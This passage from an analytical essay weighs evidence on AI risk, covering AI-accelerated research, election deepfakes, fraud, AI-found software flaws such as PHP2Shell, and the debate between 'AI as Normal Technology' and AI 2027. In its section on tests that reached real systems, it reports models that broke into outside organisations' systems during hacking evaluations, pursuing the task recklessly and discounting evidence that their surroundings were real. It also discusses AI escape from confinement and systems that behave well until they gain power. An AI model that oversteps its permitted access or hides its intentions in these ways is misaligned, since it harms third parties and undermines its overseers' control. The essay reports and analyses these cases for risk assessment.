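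There is good evidence for this in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress on the skills used in AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original tests, the length of task that leading models could complete, measured by how long people took, doubled every four months. METR's update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed also supports this, but outsiders can't check it properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating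 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as showing no clear bottleneck to AI further speeding up its own development.

But agents, too, do better on tests than in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can handle with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The tasks may not be directly comparable, but they would have to differ enormously to explain the whole gap. Agents are also weaker on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful.

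The objection is weaker for laboratory work, where somebody or something still has to handle the samples. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes specialised biological software and increasingly automated workflows, which agents could combine to take over more of the process. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Agents also still make mistakes when reading raw results from routine experiments, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a 100-task benchmark for that skill in November 2026. A novice who carries out an agent's instructions by hand can still spoil the samples, and no trial in the table measured how often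 that would happen.

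## What has happened with deployed AI: elections, fraud and computer security

Records of real incidents can show some of what controlled trials leave out, such as who misuses AI and whether anyone stops them. They are most useful when they can be compared with an earlier forecast. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) is one of the fullest early forecasts of how people would use AI to do harm. It had 26 authors, from universities, security organisations, OpenAI and elsewhere. It covers only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, so its forecast runs to early 2023.

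### The 2018 scenarios

Their main argument was that AI would make it cheaper to tailor attacks to individual victims. In 2018, a fraudster could send the same clumsy email to a million addresses or spend days researching one rich victim. Software that does the research lets the fraudster tailor emails to many people, including those who were previously not worth the effort. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become harder to trace, and attackers to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

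They illustrated these changes with scenarios, which they said were not "definitive forecasts", and gave no probabilities. The table therefore records what happened without scoring them.

| Scenario from 2018 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chatbots win a victim's trust and eventually pose as another person in a video chat | Happened; total losses unknown |
| AI finds software flaws and writes the code to exploit them | Happened, with the biggest advances after 2023; defenders use it heavily |
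| Criminals use AI-found flaws to infect hundreds of millions of devices | No known case |
| Realistic fake videos show politicians saying things they never said | Happened, often in campaigns' own advertisements |
| Voters in swing districts get propaganda tailored to each of them | Feasible, but tailoring adds little persuasion |
| An assassin hides a bomb in a commercial cleaning robot | No known case |

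The paper warned particularly about physical attacks by lone attackers and small groups with cheap drones, which Islamic State was already using. So far, though, armies have been the heaviest users. Cheap drones have since become one of the main weapons in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and some can steer themselves over the last part of the flight.

The timing of AI-assisted hacking is harder to judge. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case, but they cited a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62 percent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real attacks. Much of that evidence came from AI companies' analyses of how people used their products. Attackers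 may have been slow to take up AI, or they may have used it unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues had pointed out that investigators would struggle to tell AI from human labour or simple automation.

### Elections: volume, exposure and votes

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and said that AI was amplifying both. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested that fear against the year's elections by classifying all 78 uses of AI that WIRED had collected from around the world.

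Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his voice to read out typed messages at meetings with voters, and told people so. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid retaliation by the government. For the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the same content would never have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found misleading "cheap fakes", made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated ones. In India, somebody used ordinary editing to cut out the word "not" and make an opposition leader appear to predict his rival's victory.

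The best-known case was a recorded phone call in January 2024 in which a copy of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A human impersonator would have cost more, but the saving was small compared with those penalties.

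The cost argument is convincing for a single fake, but less so for very large numbers of them. A thousand fakes cost $300,000 at $300 each, but only $1,000 at $1 each. No one detected fakes in such numbers in 2024, but a collection built from news stories is poorly suited to counting thousands of dull AI-written posts. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that there would be no wave of AI misinformation, so they had a stake in the result. Their explanation is that distribution limits propaganda more than production does, and that false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them. A separate analysis, *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025), also found that deceptive deepfakes are only a fraction of the political ones in circulation, even around elections.

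The use of AI in political advertising rose sharply before the 2026 US midterms. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 advertisements that campaigns and other groups had made or altered with AI by 4 September, up from 33 in its May report, and put spending on showing them at just under $80 million. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) gives a later total of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies spending of about $60,000 in 2024, so the multiple mainly reflects how few such advertisements anyone had found that year.

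The $187 million paid for showing the advertisements rather than making them. In the September count, the average was nearly $500,000 per advertisement. This fits the argument about distribution well, since AI made the videos cheap to produce and organisations paid to show them to voters. It fits the 2018 scenarios of automated propaganda and Kokotajlo's similar 2021 forecast less well, because much of the activity was conventional campaign advertising produced in a new way.

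Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan researchers had found 220 of the videos by 11 October, and that more than 70 percent carried no disclosure. The true unlabelled share may well be higher, because the researchers find some advertisements by searching for AI disclaimers, which favours labelled ones. But an unlabelled video is not necessarily deceptive. Some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage, but one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described disclosure as voluntary, although some states have their own rules.

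None of these figures measures how many people watched. At an assumed price of $25 per thousand views, $187 million would buy about 7.5 billion views, or 28 per American adult, with far more in contested states than in safe ones. Exposure was probably large even if the assumed price is wrong by a factor of two or three.

Nobody seems to have measured how AI-made campaign advertisements affect votes. A fair estimate would compare them with the ordinary advertisements the same money would have bought, and the difference could be close to zero or even negative. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes growing evidence that AI-made advertisements backfire, partly because Americans distrust AI. If so, campaigns have a good reason not to label them as AI-made. The persuasion experiments don't settle how these advertisements affect votes, because they tested nine-minute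 conversations with volunteers, while a campaign video lasts perhaps thirty seconds.

Counting advertisements also wouldn't measure damage to trust. One prediction from 2018 was that people would deny genuine recordings by pointing out how easily they could be faked. Kapoor and Narayanan call this the liar's dividend and accept that it is a real danger.

### Sexual imagery and fraud

Late in 2017, people on Reddit began using AI to put other people's faces into pornographic videos. Brundage and colleagues, who were writing at the time, discussed this under political security as an early sign that people might stop believing what they see on video. They did not discuss the harm to the people whose faces were used.

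Pornography became the main harmful use of deepfakes. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the security firm Deeptrace found nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and classed 96 percent of them as pornographic. The 2018 forecasters had identified the right technology and had an example of its most common use, but they still expected the important consequences to be political. As with homelessness during the Blitz, the information was available, but the forecasters were looking for a more dramatic harm.

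The mistake matters for defence because the tools that the 2018 paper discussed for political fakes, such as ways to detect forgeries and certify genuine recordings, stop viewers from being fooled. A fake sexual image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. Removing such images and making it a crime to share them help more. The 2018 paper did note that Reddit's crackdown had probably slowed the spread of the technique. In 2025 the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

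The 2018 forecast was much better on fraud. It suggested that chatbots might eventually "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fakes.

A fraud can succeed by briefly convincing one employee, as the Arup fraud did, whereas somebody trying to swing an election has to convince thousands of voters while opponents and journalists contradict the story. WIRED's collection included four deepfakes of politicians that criminals had used in financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan treated these deepfakes as a separate problem, partly because a more sophisticated video might make a scam more likely to work.

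Lower costs also matter more to a fraudster. An attempt is worth making if

chance of success × money gained > cost of the attempt

Suppose a successful fraud brings in $2,000 (all figures are invented). If researching and trying to deceive one person costs $200, the fraudster needs to succeed one time in ten to break even. If AI cuts that cost to $1, one success in 2,000 is enough. The number of attempts could therefore rise enormously even if AI's fakes are no better than a skilled person's.

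Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how often it happens or how severe it is. It is therefore unknown how much such misuse has increased.

### Mythos and the calm that followed

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished the skill of finding a software flaw from that of exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash a program or take control of a computer.

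Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI used an index of about fifteen tests to put it about seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of three to thirteen months. The evidence that it was also better at finding flaws is mixed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked.

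The British government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn noted that these tests could not establish whether the model can attack well-defended systems. By May, Insurance Journal had published *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). However, one source in the article said that the model needed less detailed instructions than earlier ones, which lowers the skill an attacker needs.

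Anthropic had kept the model from nearly everyone, so the quiet weeks after April are weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could use such a model. Epoch AI expected that wide access would force organisations to patch their software much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind some 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024. The bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif built working exploits with help from AI. They reported the problem privately to the PHP Foundation, which released emergency fixes on 21 October.

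By then word had leaked. Attempts to use the flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, had begun on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Organisations around the world rushed to install the fixes (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*). On 22 October, Constantin (2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*) reported that Japan's banks had gone offline. The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

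SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, still largely described the situation on 26 October. The known successful attacks were against decoys, servers that researchers leave vulnerable on purpose to see who attacks them.

Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers with links to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls, the devices meant to keep intruders out of a network, at targets in four countries. One breach reached a network linked to the US government. On 30 October, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) confirmed that attackers had taken full control of some firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks but had not compromised any sites running WordPress, the most popular software for building websites.

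The mass attack on websites that people feared had not happened by the end of October, but a smaller attack had come through firewalls, which few members of the public would connect with PHP. Twenty-four firewalls is a small number compared with the 22.6 million exposed systems that Arghire reports as potentially affected. But a state looking for secrets may care more about one government network than about a million blogs, so the number of compromised machines doesn't measure how valuable an attack is to the attacker.

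Evidence from decoys suggests that patching was not the main reason the forecast failed, at least in the first week. People did act on the warning, as they did with evacuation and shelters in wartime Britain. But *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) reports 209,276 attempts on GreyNoise's decoy sensors between 21 and 28 October and only two confirmed successes, both from the same attacker on the last day. Some of those sensors were vulnerable by design, so patches can't explain why it took attackers a week to break into one. Many real servers were also still running outdated versions of PHP.

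The flaws were hard to exploit. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria wrote in late October that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, had working ones and kept them private. "We lucked out," Sanabria wrote, but added "so far". Keeping the exploits private was also a defence, which the 2018 paper had recommended borrowing from computer security. Patching probably mattered more as the weeks went on, because attackers were learning and each patched server left them one fewer target.

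On 23 November, Arghire (2026) described another flaw that reopened the same attack route in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the whole response had been an overreaction. The answer depends on what organisations knew on 21 October. On that date they had good reason to think that two thirds of the web was at risk, and they could not know how long attackers would need.

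### Tests that reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they pursued the task recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

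Brundage and colleagues could not have predicted this, because they considered only people who use or subvert AI to harm someone else's security. They deliberately excluded accidents and pointed to a separate literature on AI safety. That literature came closer, since much of it was about confining a dangerous system. But in its usual scenario, the AI tries to escape by persuading or tricking a guard. In these incidents, the testers mistakenly left the model a way out and gave it a reason to attack whatever it found.

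The parts of this route were familiar. Computer security specialists know that configuration mistakes are common, and AI safety researchers had long worried about systems that pursue a goal too literally. Few people seem to have concluded from the two that a safety test could be the source of the attack. The route also avoids several of the usual obstacles, because no criminal has to obtain the model, the testers may have removed its safeguards to measure its full ability, and it has been instructed to break in. More testing therefore means more chances for this kind of accident, unless the tests are also better isolated.

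### Outages and rushed repairs

A large number of AI-found flaws can also cause harm without an attacker. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

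The connection with AI is indirect. Organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found, and a hurried repair can break something else. The US director of national intelligence gave this as the cause of the National Security Agency's outage. No such cause has been established for the other outages, so it would be a mistake to count the grounded flights as a harm from AI.

Failures of this kind could become more common simply because organisations install more urgent repairs. Suppose an organisation installs 100 a month and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage (both figures are invented). It should expect an outage about every ten months. If the number of repairs rises by 262 percent, as the number of serious flaws did in Epoch AI's May count, the organisation should expect one about every three months, even if its engineers are just as careful. If they also test each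 repair less thoroughly, the risk rises further.

In one of the 2018 scenarios, too, a defence does damage of its own. After criminals infect hundreds of millions of devices, software companies send out a countermeasure that removes the infection but permanently disables millions more, with heating and lighting failures around the world. Brundage and colleagues expected such damage to follow a successful mass attack, whereas in November 2026 the defenders were repairing flaws before most attackers could use them.

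### What incident records miss

All the evidence above depends on somebody noticing a harm, connecting it with AI and telling others. Spies try hard not to be noticed, and "no confirmed breach" on 22 October reflected only what officials had seen. Fraud victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image may never find out, or may not want to report it. AI companies can monitor their own customers, but nobody can monitor a freely available model running on a criminal's computer. Outsiders know about the misconfigured tests largely because the companies and government testers reported them.

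Other biases make AI look more harmful than it is. Journalists have more reason to report the first fake presidential phone call than the thousandth misleading caption. People also wrongly blame AI. Kapoor and Narayanan found that one video marked as AI-generated in WIRED's collection used a hired actor.

Where two groups have collected incidents separately, their overlap gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish:

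estimated total = (cases in list A × cases in list B) ÷ cases in both

WIRED's list had 78 entries, and the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, listed 133 deepfakes related to the 2024 elections. If a hypothetical 70 cases appeared in both lists, the estimated total would be about 148, and if 50 did, it would be about 207. The method assumes that the lists are independent and cover the same kind of event over the same period, which is only partly true here, since the German Marshall Fund began collecting in September 2023. Lists that rely on news reports also tend to miss the same cases, so such an estimate would probably be too low.

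## Adoption figures and the dispute over whether slow uptake limits the danger

If people take up a technology slowly, they have time to find its faults and build defences before much depends on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will take decades to unfold and that people can stay in control of it. Those effects could still be large, since their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, sharply disagrees with this view.

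### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a research result to its effects into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption by individual people and firms follows, along with diffusion, the wider spread of use, which may require changes to organisations, habits and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not have sudden effects.

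In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest uptake where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work, they examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple methods that are decades old. A hospital tool from the software company Epic shows why institutions are cautious. The tool, designed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor already suspected an infection.

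Products also improve slowly when they have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them make millions of mistakes on public roads. Electricity had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Factory owners benefited only once they had redesigned their buildings around production lines.

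The safety argument starts from the same stages. An organisation will try a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, so a system that takes orders too literally should fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them from the shop, its owner would shut it down before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences outside the model, such as email filters and checks on people who order biological materials, to counter deliberate misuse. They leave military AI out of the analysis.

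Extending trust gradually is a good safeguard against clumsy systems but a weaker one against a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, but this is more a hope than something they have demonstrated. The models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during testing, which is supposed to catch dangerous behaviour.

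Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later corrected some misreadings of their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The thesis does not depend on AI progress slowing down, so they don't think a disappointing new model is evidence for it or a breakthrough is evidence against it. They also separate their economic argument from their safety argument. Someone can accept that AI will change the economy slowly and still doubt that it will be easy to control.

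They admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. A later talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

### The reply from the *AI 2027* authors

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the *AI 2027* team at AI Futures Project, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool in the 2010s needed meetings, a contract, technicians and training, whereas a doctor can get a chatbot's opinion by typing in the case. People can talk to a general system much as they would to an assistant, so they can use it in their work without asking their employer.

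The two sides cite different figures on how doctors use AI. *AI 2027* cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Different questions and samples could explain much of the gap, and neither figure measures how often a doctor changed a treatment because of the answer.

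The more important objection is that the danger in the *AI 2027* scenario depends on adoption by the AI companies themselves, the government and the military, not by the wider economy. An AI company is lightly regulated, its staff are expert users, and it can use a new model in its own research at once, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. *AI 2027* predicts that this research will produce superintelligence, which could then help remove the obstacles to adoption elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

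They also doubt that slow learning is a permanent limit. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so self-driving cars may have needed decades because today's AI learns inefficiently from data.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay by another critic, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But it argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and reveals little about the technology itself. It also argues that one limit on the pace of adoption has already eased. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI products still need huge amounts of hand-written code, but Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has since written about 90 percent of its own.

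### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, industries will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. They also agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn through long use in the real world. At the time, the median dates of the three *AI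 2027* authors who signed were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

None of the signatories would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would not yet be discovering new science independently in early 2029. That expectation already looks doubtful, since AI systems have solved several famous open problems in mathematics, although mathematicians guided some of the work.

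Both camps predicted gradual uptake for the next few years, so adoption figures showing gradual uptake in 2026 are not evidence for one over the other.

### What the adoption figures count

Anyone who has tried a chatbot once or twice can count as a user, so the broadest measures produce the largest numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey's estimate of the effect on labour productivity follows from a simple product:

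gain in productivity = share of hours with AI × gain per hour

The published estimates put the productivity gain for the whole economy at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI makes each hour of work done with it 25 percent more productive.

The figures for 2026 come from surveys that count different things. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* covers individuals, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers employees, and the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* covers firms. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives the Census Bureau's count of businesses, and McKinsey surveyed companies about profit for *The state of AI in 2026*. The revenue figures come from a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's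 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| People worldwide who use AI | 2026 | More than 1 billion |
| Americans who use generative AI at work or privately | May 2026 | 62% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
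| US firms using AI in at least one business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% (32% weighted by employment) |
| US businesses using AI, by the Census Bureau's count | Reported in December 2026 | 25% |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 2026 | 37% |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier |

Weighting firms by employment nearly doubles the share that use AI, because large firms adopt it more often. McKinsey's 37 percent figure includes any effect on profit, however small, and had not risen since the previous survey. It can exceed the Census Bureau's 25 percent because McKinsey surveys a different set of companies.

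The survey of firms gives some support to both sides. Workers were using AI in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent had adopted it for a business function, and either kind of use can occur without the other. This fits the claim that AI spreads without a decision by management. But 57 percent of the adopting firms used it in three or fewer functions, and about two thirds of firms used it to augment people's work.

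Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but a company can grow this fast while most businesses use little or no AI. Its revenue of $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, even if every customer were American. Revenue also depends on how heavily customers use AI, and a software firm running agents all day may pay more than thousands of people who ask a chatbot for recipes.

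Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, to about $320 billion, or 1 percent of the economy. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue in 2025, so this is possible, but it would be rash to count on it because few companies of that size have ever grown so fast.

Economists disagree about whether AI already shows up in national statistics. Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but called the evidence for the whole economy early and mixed. The economist Alex Imas had thought that the gains were not yet visible in the aggregate data. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to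 the data, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that he now saw signs of AI's contribution.

Comparisons with earlier technologies also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and cites ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those were curious early users, and that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million. They are right that two months is too short for people to reorganise their work. But growth later sped up, and more than a billion users within four years does not seem like an ordinary pace, even if many of them do little with it.

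One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows that a barrier to adoption can also disappear quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably take this as evidence that products matter as much as models. It also means that use had been low partly because the model menu was awkward, which OpenAI could fix with one update.

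### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. Narayanan's slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, put this quotation next to projections that the profession will grow for decades. In May 2026, Thompson reported that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising.

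The capability forecast was partly right. AI systems can match specialists at finding particular problems in an image, and American regulators have authorised hundreds of them. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which involved about 80,000 women, AI sorted the scans so that most needed one radiologist instead of two. This cut the reading workload by 44 percent while finding at least as many cancers. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that his forecast had been only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair defence of the forecast, but it doesn't justify his advice, which was about the whole job.

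Part of the explanation is that radiologists also advise on which scan a patient needs, carry out procedures such as biopsies and discuss difficult cases with other doctors, while a typical AI product looks for a few specific findings. But Narayanan doubts that this explains everything, because the projected growth doesn't seem to rest on any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI.

Liability and regulation help explain why a doctor still reads the scan even when the software is good. If the reading misses a tumour, the patient may sue, and a hospital that had removed the doctor would have to defend that decision in court. Regulators authorise each product for a stated use, usually to assist a doctor. Insurers are also used to paying for a doctor's reading.

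Demand can then turn a saving in time into more work. Suppose that reading images takes 40 percent of a radiologist's hours and that AI halves it (both figures are invented). Each scan then needs 20 percent less of the radiologist's time. If the number of scans rises by 25 percent, hospitals need exactly as many radiologists as before:

0.8 × 1.25 = 1

An ageing population needs more scans anyway, and quicker readings give doctors a reason to order more. This growing demand is probably the main reason radiologist employment has risen, since the other explanations account only for why it did not collapse.

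Training a radiologist in the United States takes about ten years from the start of medical school. In 2016, Hinton advised against training more radiologists because he expected AI to read scans instead. If medical schools and hospitals had followed his advice, patients would now be waiting longer to have their scans read.

This case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs in regulated professions. It is much weaker evidence about danger. Lawsuits, licences and payment rules slowed AI down in hospitals, but criminals ignore all of these, and few of them apply to an AI company that uses a model for its own research.

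### Whether the danger needs wide adoption

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view of people who expect superintelligence soon into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Business surveys are relevant to the third claim, although they describe the uptake of much weaker systems. They have almost no bearing on the first two, because a single company could make both come true while other organizations were still slow to adopt AI.

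The main disagreement is about whether a system could gain dangerous power before society at large has chosen to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. On their view, a highly capable system in a laboratory has only the power that people and institutions give it, and better technical design can't remove those external limits. *AI 2027* argues that adoption by a few powerful actors would be enough to make a system dangerous.

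Narayanan and Kapoor's position is weakest here. Their essay excludes military AI, so it does not address one of the three adopters that matter most in the *AI 2027* scenario. Their main reply about the AI companies is that research will run into outside bottlenecks, such as the need for real-world experiments. That is plausible for medicine or economic policy, but less so for AI research, much of which runs on the company's own computers.

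A lone attacker doesn't need AI to be widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences against such an attacker, but defences also have to spread. Many websites were still running outdated versions of PHP when attackers began to exploit its flaws in October 2026. Slow uptake by defenders increases the danger if attackers adopt AI quickly. Both camps accept part of this argument in the joint statement, which says that deploying AI may help defenders prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

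Slow uptake limits harms that need many users or employers, such as sudden mass unemployment or the same error repeated in thousands of hospitals. For these harms, figures like the 16 percent of employees who use AI daily are good evidence that there is still time to act.

### Evidence that would change minds

Narayanan and Kapoor named the adoption rate of new AI applications as a key metric to track, and wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Their view would be seriously weakened if hospitals, courts or banks began letting AI make important decisions without review within a year or two of each new model's release. A steep rise in the share of working hours that involve AI, followed by an unmistakable jump in national productivity, would also count against it, but the number of people with access to a chatbot would not.

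According to the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. OpenAI and Meta both launched personal agents in 2026 that act on a user's behalf. They fit his description only if they work reliably with little setup, and judging that requires data on how often they fail at ordinary errands.

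The argument in *AI 2027* depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, so it makes little difference whether the Census Bureau's adoption figure is 25 percent or 50. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed favours the argument. If AI came to do nearly all of a leading company's research and progress still failed to accelerate over the next year or two, the paper's central claim would look wrong.

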